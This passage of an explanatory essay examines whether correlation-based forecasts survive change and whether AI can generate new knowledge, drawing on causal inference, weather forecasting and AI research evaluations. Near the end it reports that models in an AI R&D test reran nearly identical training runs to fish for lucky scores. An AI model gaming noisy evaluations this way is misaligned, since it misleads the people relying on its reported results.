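Scores for hiring, child welfare or the risk of dropping out are harder to check, because the outcomes take months or years to appear and the organisation's own decisions affect them. A buyer can still run a simple test in which the vendor scores the company's current employees or customers and someone locks the scores away so that nobody acts on them. A year later, the company checks how well the scores predicted what happened and whether they did better than a guess based on a few background facts.

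## Whether forecasts without causal mechanisms survive change

A vendor's score can pass a year-long test and still fail the next year if conditions change. Critics who think prediction needs causal mechanisms build on this point, arguing that a correlation lasts only as long as the process that produces it. Processes change, often because someone has acted on a forecast. A model that has learned only the correlation cannot predict the effects of the change, so it fails in a recession or after a new policy, when people need it most.

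A distribution shift is a change in the world that makes new cases differ systematically from those a model learned from. Some shifts are harmless. Suppose 20 percent of a bank's low-income borrowers default, 5 percent of its high-income borrowers do, and the two groups are equal in size. If the bank opens branches in poorer districts and the low-income share rises to three-quarters, the overall default rate rises from 12.5 to 16.25 percent. A model that uses income will predict this rise without retraining. But if a recession doubles the default rate of low-income borrowers, the relation between income and default has changed, and the model will be wrong. A harmful shift of this kind probably affected Google Flu Trends when people's searches changed.

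### Seeing, intervening and imagining otherwise

Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) explains what correlations leave out by sorting questions into three levels. Association, or seeing, concerns what one fact indicates about another, such as whether a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. Intervention, or doing, concerns what would happen if someone changed something, such as doubling a price. Counterfactuals, or imagining, concern what would have happened if things had gone differently, such as whether a headache would have stopped without the aspirin. Information from a lower level is never enough to answer a question at a higher one.

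A hypothetical example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose half of a shop's customers take great care of their teeth. On each visit, 80 percent of them buy toothpaste and 50 percent buy floss. Among the other customers, 20 percent buy toothpaste and 10 percent buy floss. Within each group, buying one product has no effect on buying the other. Overall, 42 percent of toothpaste buyers also buy floss, compared with 18 percent of customers who don't buy toothpaste.

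If the shop gave everyone free toothpaste, however, 30 percent of customers would buy floss, the same as before, because a free tube does not make anyone more careful. Pearl writes such an intervention as do(x). When a third factor z influences both x and y, and nothing else does, the answer is

$$P(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

Here z is the type of customer, and the sum is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. The counterfactual probability is 1. One purchase never affects the other, so a customer who bought both products would still have bought floss if the toothpaste had sold out.

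The shop can make this calculation only if it knows which customers take care of their teeth and that nothing else links the two purchases. Its receipts would look the same if buying toothpaste reminded people to buy floss. In that case, free toothpaste would raise the share who buy floss from 30 to 42 percent. The shop could not tell which explanation is right by collecting more receipts.

When Pearl dismisses deep learning, the training of large neural networks, as curve fitting, he means that it belongs on the lowest level of his causal hierarchy. Some researchers objected that curve fitting seeks the closest possible match to the data, while deep learning tries to avoid matching the data too closely. Pearl replied that this difference doesn't matter if the system works only from observed data.

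Pearl's description is correct for a system that learns only from passive records. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restates it as a mathematical impossibility that neither more data nor a bigger model can overcome. But the same passage makes an exception for a system with "supplementary causal knowledge", and a language model may get some from its training text. That text includes reports of drug trials, so the model has learned from other people's interventions. An agent that tries out commands and sees the results also makes its own interventions. Pearl's description therefore suits a loan-scoring formula better than the AI of 2026. It still applies to a language model when the question is about an intervention that nobody has tried and the reports in its training text do not explain what would happen.

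### The Lucas critique

Pearl notes that past sales cannot show what doubling a price would do, because customers will react to the new price. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships estimated from past data are a poor guide to the effects of a new economic policy, because people's behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect.

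Suppose that unemployment in a country, u, depends on how much inflation, π, exceeds the inflation people expected, πᵉ. All the figures are percentages:

$$u = 5 - 0.5\,(\pi - \pi^e)$$

When prices rise unexpectedly, employers mistake the rise for stronger demand and hire more people. The central bank aims for 2 percent inflation for decades, and everyone expects that rate, but actual inflation varies by chance. An analyst finds that unemployment was 5 percent in years with 2 percent inflation and 4 percent in years with 4 percent inflation. The pattern also holds in years the analyst set aside for testing.

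The central bank then decides to keep inflation at 4 percent permanently. At first unemployment falls to 4 percent, as the analyst predicted. But people come to expect 4 percent inflation, employers are no longer surprised, and unemployment returns to 5 percent while inflation stays at the new, higher rate.

An economist who knew the full equation could have warned the central bank. But a partly wrong mechanism can be worse than none. If the economist had assumed that people adjust their expectations at once, when they actually take three years, the analyst's correlation would have given the better forecast in the first year. The correlation would also have kept giving good forecasts if the bank had never tried to exploit it.

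### Forecasts that change the outcome

A forecast can also change behaviour when nobody announces a new policy. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their example, a bank charges a borrower more interest because it predicts a high risk of default, and the extra interest makes default more likely.

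Ordinary training assumes that the data come from a fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues instead let the distribution depend on the model's settings θ, and write the average loss as

$$PR(\theta) = E_{Z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

Z is a case, such as a borrower's details and whether they repaid, and ℓ is the penalty for the model's error on it. Changing θ therefore changes both the forecasts and the cases. A model is at a stable point, θ*, if no other settings would do better on the data that result from using it:

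$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} E_{Z \sim D(\theta^{*})}\big[\ell(Z;\theta)\big]$$

Suppose 6 percent of a group of borrowers would default at the bank's lowest interest rate. The bank charges more for each percentage point of risk it predicts, which adds 0.4 points to the default rate. It predicts 6 percent, and 8.4 percent default. After retraining the model, it predicts 8.4 percent, and 9.36 percent default. The forecast and the default rate get closer with each retraining and settle at 10 percent, the stable point.

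From then on the forecast is right every year, and testing it on later events would reveal no problem. Yet the forecast causes four in every ten defaults. The bank could reduce its error by predicting no risk at all. It would then charge everyone the lowest rate, 6 percent would default, and the average squared error would fall from 0.09 to 0.06. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes learning, which fits the model to people's behaviour, from steering, which changes the behaviour.

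Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable point if the loss has a suitable shape and a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. If people react too strongly, retraining may never settle. For example, if every 100 extra cars in a traffic forecast cause 150 drivers to choose another road, each new forecast will miss by more than the last. Retraining can also settle on a bad model, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes cases in which the loss at the stable point is as large as possible.

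These results weaken the claim that forecasts need mechanisms. The bank made its forecast accurate again without knowing why its borrowers had changed, and *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods that learn continuously also converge to stability. But by retraining in this way, the bank never learns that only 6 percent would default at the lowest rate. To find out, it must try the lower rate or already know how interest affects repayment. Retraining also requires new outcomes, which can take years for a mortgage.

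### What coping with change requires

Pearl goes further and claims that a system needs a causal model to cope with a changed environment at all. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a version of this claim. They consider an agent, which here means anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, facing many possible shifts σ. After each shift, its average payoff U must be within a small amount δ of the best possible:

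$$E^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge E^{\pi_\sigma^{*}}[U] - \delta$$

Here π_σ is the agent's way of choosing after the shift, and π*_σ is the best way. If the agent meets this standard for every shift in a large set, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of its environment. For small δ, the reconstruction error grows in proportion to δ, and when δ is zero the reconstruction is exact.

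The umbrella decision illustrates the idea behind the proof. With Gans's figures, a person should carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 20 percent. Suppose rain never falls from a clear sky, and an experimenter can fill the sky with clouds or clear it. The experimenter announces the probability of clouds and watches whether the person takes an umbrella. If the person starts taking it when that probability passes 50 percent, clouds must bring rain 40 percent of the time, because half of 40 percent is 20 percent. Next, the experimenter pushes a barometer's needle down by hand and tells the person. A person who copes well with this shift ignores the needle, and the experimenter can infer that barometers don't cause rain.

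The theorem has demanding assumptions. The agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable, and with random mixtures of them. It knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain afterwards. The best action must depend on the state of the environment, and the agent's action must not change that state. This last condition excludes the bank that raises defaults by charging more interest. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this condition, and a later paper cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) extends the result to such cases.

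Both sides can use the theorem. It supports Pearl, because a system that knows only correlations cannot handle every shift of this kind. Richens and Everitt add that no training method will help if the training data contain too little information to identify the causes. But the theorem applies however the agent was trained, so if a neural network handles a wide range of shifts, critics cannot dismiss it as a mere collection of correlations. Its behaviour contains a causal model, whether or not its developers intended one.

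Few real forecasters have to meet such a high standard. A supermarket needs good bread forecasts through holidays, heatwaves and price changes, but not after every conceivable intervention on its customers. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would reveal only part of the causal model. The theorem therefore cannot establish how much causal knowledge a particular forecaster needs, because that depends on which changes the forecaster will face.

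### Predicting orbits without gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2025) tests whether learning to predict accurately leads a network to discover the underlying mechanism. The history of astronomy suggests it might. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by gravity. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

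They then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass, which doesn't include distance. With a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

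The experiment gives critics good evidence that successful prediction does not imply an understanding that carries over to new tasks. The network predicted orbits, its original task, very well without Newton's law. But every solar system in the experiment obeyed that law, so Vafa and colleagues did not test whether the orbit forecasts would fail if conditions changed.

A follow-up from Stanford trained a network that did encode the force. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) gave their network exact coordinates, whereas Vafa's had received each position as one of thousands of separate tokens. They also added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network's internal activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly when it was given 100 past positions, but when it was given only two, it encoded the force almost perfectly instead.

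The researchers chose two past positions because, in Newton's physics, two are enough to calculate the next, so they used their knowledge of the law to guide the network towards it. The network with the long history made better forecasts because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that only a model based on forces could handle an unfamiliar situation, but they call this speculation. A natural test would be to send a second star through the solar system.

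### Two ways to forecast the weather

Weather forecasting is a more practical test because learned models compete there with models that contain the causal mechanism. Both start from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which weather services produce by combining observations with a recent forecast. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes. It repeats this until it reaches the forecast day. Clouds and turbulence are often smaller than a box, so the model uses approximate formulas for them.

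A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network, which learns from decades of records to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead. It forecasts further ahead by using its own prediction as the next starting point. Either type of model can produce an ensemble, a set of different forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the weather is.

The learned weather models still depend partly on physics. Most of them learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which used a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations. *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) describes how the centre trained its own learned system, also called AIFS, on ERA5 and on starting estimates from its current physics-based model. Most learned models also need such an estimate to begin each forecast. Their success shows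 that a network can learn from the results of the physics and then forecast without solving the equations, but it does not prove that people could have forecast the weather this well without understanding the atmosphere.

AIFS has run alongside the physics-based system as an official service since 25 February 2025, and its ensemble version since that July. According to *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026), AIFS is ten times faster and uses about a thousandth of the energy. The energy figure needs some caution, because *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) found no published measurements of the energy used to produce a forecast with any of the systems it assessed. The figure also excludes the energy used to create ERA5.

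Whether machine-learned weather models are more accurate than physics-based ones depends on the system. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS beat the physics-based model on the vast majority of variables and forecast lengths when each produced a single forecast. For ensembles, *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* found the physics-based system substantially better at every length it examined, though statistical corrections removed much of the difference. Google's machine-learned ensembles have done better. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts of temperature over land three days ahead, using a score that measures how far the whole ensemble is from the observed value. Google's WeatherNext 2 had 25 percent less error than ECMWF's physics-based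 ensemble, and Google's older GenCast had 17 percent less.

### Record-breaking weather

A weather model's average score is a poor guide to how well it will forecast a heatwave hotter than any in its training data. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected cases from 2018 and 2020 in which the heat, cold or wind at a location broke the 1979–2017 record for that month. They compared three learned models with HRES, ECMWF's most detailed physics-based forecast. The learned models generally forecast ordinary weather better, but HRES was better on records at almost every forecast length. The more a temperature exceeded the old record, the more the learned models underestimated it.

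This result strongly supports critics of learned models, but part of it comes from how these models produce a single forecast. Suppose the record is 38 degrees and a day has an even chance of reaching 30 or 40. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast the average, 35, so it will miss the possible record even if it has the odds right. HRES simulates one possible course of events and may well forecast 40. It will sometimes give a false alarm, but a test that looks only at days with records will not count those.

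Zhang and colleagues had anticipated this problem and found that HRES also performed better on days when a model forecast a record. Zhang later worked with Biegert and others on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), which counted misses and false alarms for 2022. The table gives its results for heat records.

| Model | Records it missed | Forecast records that did not happen | Records forecast for each one that happened |
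|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |

HRES did best when Biegert and colleagues scored only the records that happened. But at longer forecast lengths it did much worse than the learned models on a score that can count a false alarm three times as heavily as a similar miss. The four models generally contained about the same amount of information about coming records, and differed mainly in how readily they forecast one. A city that would rather open cooling centres unnecessarily than be unprepared for record heat might prefer HRES. That choice depends on the payoffs, which the economists treat as a matter of judgment.

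Ensembles avoid much of the difficulty because they give probabilities. Wessel and colleagues found that 39 to 45 percent of the heat records of 2022, depending on the forecast length, were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, the range was 9 to 17 percent. When London broke its heat record on 19 July, the temperature was higher than every physics-based forecast made 12 hours earlier, but the learned models had assigned a substantial probability to temperatures near the one observed.

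A simple statistical correction brought the physics-based ensemble's misses down to 9 to 16 percent, so many of them came from a bias that could be estimated from past errors. WeatherNext 2 still gave better probabilities for records, and it also did better at weather stations, though by a smaller margin. Results against ERA5 were mixed, partly because ERA5 and ECMWF's later estimates differ on where records occurred. Wessel and colleagues studied only temperature in one year, and ECMWF has since improved its ensemble.

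AI forecasts of tropical cyclones are similarly mixed. People deciding whether to evacuate an island need forecasts of both a storm's location and the strength of its winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) scored 41 storms from 2025 and found that WeatherNext 2 forecast the storm's location better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90 percent of them. But WeatherNext 2 tended to underestimate the strongest winds, and the physics-based ensemble came closer.

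In May, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's press release about Zhang's study (KIT, 2026) quoted a co-author as saying that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events. The October results weaken that claim for heat, though not for cyclone winds. They don't prove that learned models can handle anything unprecedented, because a temperature that breaks London's record may be common in Madrid. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

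### A warmer climate

Climate change is a harder test, because the climate everywhere moves away from the training data. Landsberg (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, found that learned models predicted northern winter temperatures over land that were too low, resembling those of 15 to 20 years earlier. In the climate model, the error was largest where warming had been greatest. *WIND* (2026) explains that a learned model started from a warmer atmosphere tends to drift back towards the climate of its training data.

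In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) compared several learned models over 1979–2024, giving them observed sea surface temperatures. The models reproduced the past climate as well as a conventional physics-based model, but some underestimated the warming trend, and their predictions diverged in tests outside the training data. For a ten-day forecast, a small bias towards the old climate may matter little, and regular retraining can reduce it. The argument for mechanisms is much stronger for long-range projections, because there are no data yet from the future climate to retrain on.

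Weather forecasting also doesn't test part of that argument, because the atmosphere does not react to the forecast, whereas borrowers react to interest rates. No one has equations for borrowers as reliable as those for air, so a bank's alternative to a fitted model may be a causal theory that is itself wrong. A bank can partly check its model by fitting it to loans made before 2008 and scoring it on what happened to borrowers in 2009, though the next recession may not resemble that one.

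## Whether prediction from data can produce new ideas

A bank can learn from old loan records how borrowers behaved in an earlier recession, but there are no records of how people will use a product that nobody has made, or of what an experiment that nobody has run will find. In *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), the management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that such cases are beyond the limit of prediction. They hold that AI predicts from past data, while people can start from a theory of what causes what and then produce data that did not exist before.

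Felin and Holweg's central idea is data-belief asymmetry, which means holding a belief that the present evidence does not support and then looking for evidence for it. The usual ideal of rationality is to believe something only as strongly as the evidence warrants, and psychologists tend to treat departures from this ideal as biases, such as wishful thinking. Felin and Holweg reply that new knowledge often begins with such a departure, because somebody has to take an idea seriously before the evidence for it exists.

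### What the Wright brothers did

Their main example is heavier-than-air flight. In 1888 the geologist Joseph LeConte pointed out that no flying bird weighed more than 50 pounds and that big birds such as ostriches could not fly. He concluded that a machine carrying a person could not fly either. The physicist Lord Kelvin and the astronomer Simon Newcomb also dismissed the idea. Otto Lilienthal, a German gliding pioneer, died in a crash in 1896. In 1903 the scientist Samuel Langley's attempt at flight failed in front of a large audience, and *The New York Times* estimated that success would take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew nine weeks after Langley's failure.

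Wilbur Wright had described himself in a letter as "afflicted with the belief that flight is possible". The brothers got records of earlier attempts from the Smithsonian Institution and studied why each had failed. LeConte had looked at how much birds weighed, but the Wrights watched how birds positioned their wings in a turn. They decided that building a flying machine meant solving the problems of lift, propulsion and steering.

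Engineers of the time calculated lift with a formula like this:

$$L = k\,S\,V^2\,C_L$$

L is the lift, S the area of the wings, V the speed through the air and k a constant for air pressure. C_L depends on the shape of the wing and its angle to the wind. Doubling the speed quadruples the lift, so a heavy machine can fly if its engine pushes it fast enough. LeConte's correlation between weight and flightlessness came from birds, which had only muscles, and it did not carry over to a machine with an engine.

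Good values of C_L were hard to find. Full-size trials were expensive and dangerous, so the Wrights built a wind tunnel and measured the lift on wings of many shapes, sizes and angles. Felin and Holweg report that some of Lilienthal's figures, which came from a single wing shape, were too high. The brothers designed their aircraft from their own measurements and controlled its roll by twisting the wings.

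### From flight to AI

The argument about AI has four premises.

1. An AI system's outputs reflect patterns in the data it learned from.
2. A truly new idea has little support in existing data and may conflict with it.
3. A system that fits its beliefs to existing data will therefore overlook or reject the idea.
4. People can pursue the idea anyway, work out what would make it succeed, and run experiments that supply the missing data.

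Felin and Holweg conclude that AI cannot create new knowledge, except by the occasional fluke, and that people should keep making the decisions in uncertain and unfamiliar situations.

Felin and Holweg support premise 4 with the way children learn to talk. A child hears about 36.5 million words by the age of five. By early 2024, developers had trained language models on about 13 trillion tokens, roughly 350,000 times as many. Because children say new things after hearing so little, Felin and Holweg infer that people must contribute something beyond the data. The comparison is good evidence that children learn more from each word than language models do, but it does not show what a system can produce after learning from trillions of tokens.

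Felin and Holweg offer a thought experiment for premise 3, about a language model trained in 1633 on everything written up to then. Nearly all those texts put the Earth at the centre, so if someone asked the model whether Galileo was right that the Earth goes round the Sun, its answer would be that he was deluded. They argue that a model's only measure of a claim's truth is how often its training text repeats the claim.

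This description of AI was already doubtful in 2024, and it fits later models less well. A developer who rewards correct answers can train a model to reject what most of its sources say. The developer needs some way to check the answers, and in 1633 observations of the sky could have provided one. Galileo had seen Venus go through a full set of phases, which Ptolemy's Earth-centred system could not produce. Rewarding a program for predicting new observations of Venus could have led it to reject Ptolemy's system, but those observations would not have favoured Galileo's system over a rival in which the planets circled the Sun and the Sun circled the Earth.

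Felin and Holweg summarise Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *Prediction Machines* as a chain from data to information to prediction to decision, and they "disagree with the importance placed on prediction". They accept that prediction works well for routine decisions, but they think existing data is usually a poor guide to rare and important ones, such as what kind of company to build.

Felin and Holweg's summary of the economists' argument leaves out judgment, which the economists have always treated as a separate input. The economists' 2025 model includes opportunity judgment, the ability to notice that something could be started or improved, which is close to what Felin and Holweg want to defend. Felin and Holweg add that an innovator also needs a causal theory to know which experiment to run. The main disagreement is over whether machines can supply such a theory. The economists' formal model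 cannot settle this because it assumes that judgment is human.

### How strong the evidence against flight was

Felin and Holweg write that no "rational Bayesian" should have believed in heavier-than-air flight. A Bayesian revises the odds of a claim by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. After one failed attempt to fly,

$$\frac{P(\text{possible}\mid\text{failure})}{P(\text{impossible}\mid\text{failure})} = \frac{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{possible})}{1}\times\frac{P(\text{possible})}{P(\text{impossible})}$$

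Every attempt fails if flight is impossible, so the denominator of the likelihood ratio is 1. Suppose someone starts with even odds that flight is possible and thinks that, if it is, 99 percent of attempts will still fail. After 100 independent failures, that person should still give flight a 27 percent chance. Someone who started with the same odds but expected half of all attempts to succeed if flight is possible should be down to 3 percent after five failures.

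How much the crashes counted against flight therefore depended on a theory of why machines crash. This supports Felin and Holweg's view that data means little without theory. But it also means that someone following the evidence need not have given up, and some of the evidence was favourable. Lilienthal had made about 2,000 glides before the one that killed him, and in 1896 Langley had flown an unpiloted steam-powered model more than half a mile.

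A person can test an idea without believing in it. If an experiment costs $1,000 and has a 1 percent chance of leading to something worth $1 million, it gains $9,000 on average. A sensible investor would pay for it even if a good forecaster said it would probably fail. Felin and Holweg measure the strength of a belief by a person's willingness to act on it, which mixes up how likely success is with how much it would be worth.

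The example also has a selection problem, which Felin and Holweg acknowledge when they say they chose it "opportunistically". If 1,000 people each pursue an idea with a 1 percent chance of being right, about ten will succeed. A historian who studied only those ten would conclude that ignoring the evidence works. Lilienthal and Langley also believed in flight, so belief cannot explain why only the Wrights succeeded. The brothers' careful measurements are a better explanation.

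### Replies from other researchers

The dispute continued in March 2026 in *Strategy Science*, the journal that published the article, with *Can AI Do Strategy?* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a debate among eight scholars. Felipe Csaszar answered that people, too, learn only from past experience. He expects AI to reach new ideas by searching huge numbers of combinations and by having several programs propose and criticise plans. He cites a study in which experienced investors rated a language model's business plans above those that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up programme. This is weak evidence of originality, since investors may like a plan because it resembles earlier successes.

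Karim Lakhani argued in the same debate that most innovation combines existing knowledge, and that even the Wrights built on 30 years of aviation research. Felin answers that there are far too many possible combinations to try, most of them useless, and that people can use a theory to decide which ones deserve attention. This is a good objection to blind search, but it is less effective against a program that learns from each failure where to look next, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did by playing against itself.

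Felin also pointed to a real version of the 1633 experiment, the Ranke-4B models, which researchers at the University of Zurich trained only on texts from before cut-off dates such as 1913 and 1946. According to Felin, these models repeat the dominant beliefs of their time and produce nothing useful about the future. He gives no scores, though, and a fair test would compare the models with people of the same period, most of whom did not foresee the next few decades either.

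Rosco Hunter gave an earlier reply in *A Review of "Theory Is All You Need" by Felin and Holwig*, an April 2024 review of a draft. Hunter asked the language model Claude 3 Sonnet whether a table is conscious, and its answer was no. When Hunter told it to answer as a creative scientist who explains unexpected phenomena, its answer was that the table might be. A model's output can therefore express a belief that the evidence doesn't support. But producing unlikely ideas is easy, and the example doesn't show that a model can pick out the few worth testing.

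Hunter's other point is more damaging to Felin and Holweg's argument. An experiment is a sequence of actions, and a model that can learn which word comes next might also learn which action comes next. Hunter agreed that a system unable to act on the world could not produce new knowledge about it, but by January 2026 some systems could run experiments. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes one that takes hundreds of research ideas from a language model, turns them into working code, runs the experiments in parallel and uses the results to guide later ideas. Such a system still learned from old text, as in premise 1, but it also gets new evidence from its experiments.

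### Proofs that no training text contained

Mathematics provides a clear test of whether AI can find something new, because a computer can check every step of a proof. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounted that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which a player colours points, and the colour of one point determines what colour a linked point should be. It holds that no efficient method can reliably distinguish puzzles in which a player can satisfy nearly all the links from those in which a player can satisfy hardly any (assuming, as most experts do, that P and NP differ). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

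On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, published by Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with the company's model, Claude. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so the proof is evidence of what a person and a model can do together. The community that maintains Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified it the next day.

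Neither proof shows an AI system going against the evidence, since most mathematicians already expected the Riemann hypothesis to be true. A less famous result comes closer. In October, OpenAI published an AI-generated method for multiplying two large n-digit numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps. The mathematician David Harvey wrote in a note that month that experts had widely believed n log n to be the best possible. A model that only repeated the prevailing view, like the imaginary model of 1633, would have predicted that no such method existed.

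Famous proofs, like the Wright brothers, are selected successes, so they don't show how often AI fails on open problems. But Felin and Holweg claimed that AI *cannot* produce new knowledge, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute that. In a footnote, they said they were discussing past and current AI and that future systems might reproduce human reasoning. Elsewhere, however, they called the limits "structural", and *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, a 2025 Communications of the ACM column by Felin and Mari Sako, states that reasoning against the data and generating new data by experiment "cannot be automated".

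Felin and Holweg rank formulating a problem above solving one, and their example is the Wrights' division of flight into lift, propulsion and steering. These three cases don't challenge that part of their argument, because people had posed all three problems long before.

### A training method that AI did not find

AI has done worse at some research on AI itself. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models tried to invent a better way of training language models. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time but no internet access. The research group Epoch AI, which ran the test, compared their results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

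OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, or 15 percent after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 made no real progress, achieving 2 percent according to the longer report by Owen (2026). Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a lucky score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

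This seems to support Felin and Holweg, but two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, still fell short of the human method even though they had probably seen it in their training data. A shortage of new ideas can't explain that. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is also a bottleneck. The same would be true for a person with a sound theory but poor laboratory skills.

### Whether quick checking explains the difference

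An obvious explanation is that AI does well when it can check its work quickly. Felin and Holweg's critics and supporters both lean towards this view. Csaszar argues that AI will learn strategy only if researchers find ways to score it. The introduction to the March issue, also called *Can AI Do Strategy?*, predicts that AI will enter strategic work where its performance is easiest to measure, not where the work requires the deepest reasoning.

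Other tests fit the pattern. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* tested 18 models on a task with rapid feedback, training a small language model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible. Fable 5 closed 82 percent of the gap between the starting point and a record that dozens of people had built over months, according to Build Fast with AI's *AI News Today August 24 2026* (2026), a software vendor's news blog. At the other extreme, MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues in which agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The original researchers graded the results and rejected both.

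| Task | How to check a result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | A computer checks the proof exactly | Proved |
| Training in fewer steps | Count the steps in a training run | Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record |
| Inventing a training method | Compare scores that vary by luck | 15% and 2% of the human gain |
| Two open research questions | Experts read the finished work | Scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 |

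The same model, Fable 5, attempted both training tasks, and it had less computing time for the one it did well on, at most eight days on eight chips, or 1,536 GPU-hours. Familiarity could account for much of the difference in results. People had been improving the speed record in public for months, so the model's training data may have included many useful tricks, while Epoch AI had chosen a method for the other task that was not in that data.

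A useful check needs to be consistent as well as fast. The agents in Epoch AI's test could score their own methods, but the scores were noisy. The best of ten runs of a useless method will typically score about one and a half standard deviations above the method's true average. A proof checker gives the same verdict every time, so resubmitting a bad proof doesn't help.

Even when a proof checker can test a construction exactly, somebody or something still has to come up with one that passes, and the checker rejects almost everything that anyone could type into it. Checking explains how AI developers can train a model on mathematics without human graders and how a model can discard its mistakes, but it cannot by itself explain where a completely new construction came from.

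People also benefit from quick checks. The Wright brothers' wind tunnel let them test a wing without building a glider and risking a life flying it. Once they had the tunnel and knew they wanted more lift for less drag, a program could have taken over much of the search for a good wing. It is harder to say whether a program would have produced the idea of building the tunnel, or of treating steering as a problem separate from lift.

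The most defensible version of Felin and Holweg's claim is that AI has yet to show it can reliably choose what to test when nobody can say in advance what success would look like. There is little direct evidence for this. Kirgis and colleagues attributed their agents' failures partly to uncreative responses to flaws in the research design, but they studied only two papers. The limit may be temporary, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models are getting better at hard-to-score tasks as well.

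A narrower version of the claim, limited to business, has better support. Felin cites a study by Bonelli of venture capital firms that adopted machine learning to choose investments. These firms favoured start-ups that resembled past successes and were less likely than other firms to back the unusual companies that became rare, very large successes.

Part of the reason may be what the firms had their models predict. Suppose a dollar invested in a familiar kind of company has a 40 percent chance of returning $3, and a dollar invested in an unfamiliar kind has a 1 percent chance of returning $200. A model that ranks companies by their chance of success will rank the familiar one higher, even though it returns $1.20 on average and the unfamiliar one returns $2. Predicting returns instead would help only if the model could distinguish a 1 percent chance from a half-percent chance, at which the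 unfamiliar company would just break even on average. That would require data on well over a thousand comparable companies, which don't exist for a new kind of business.
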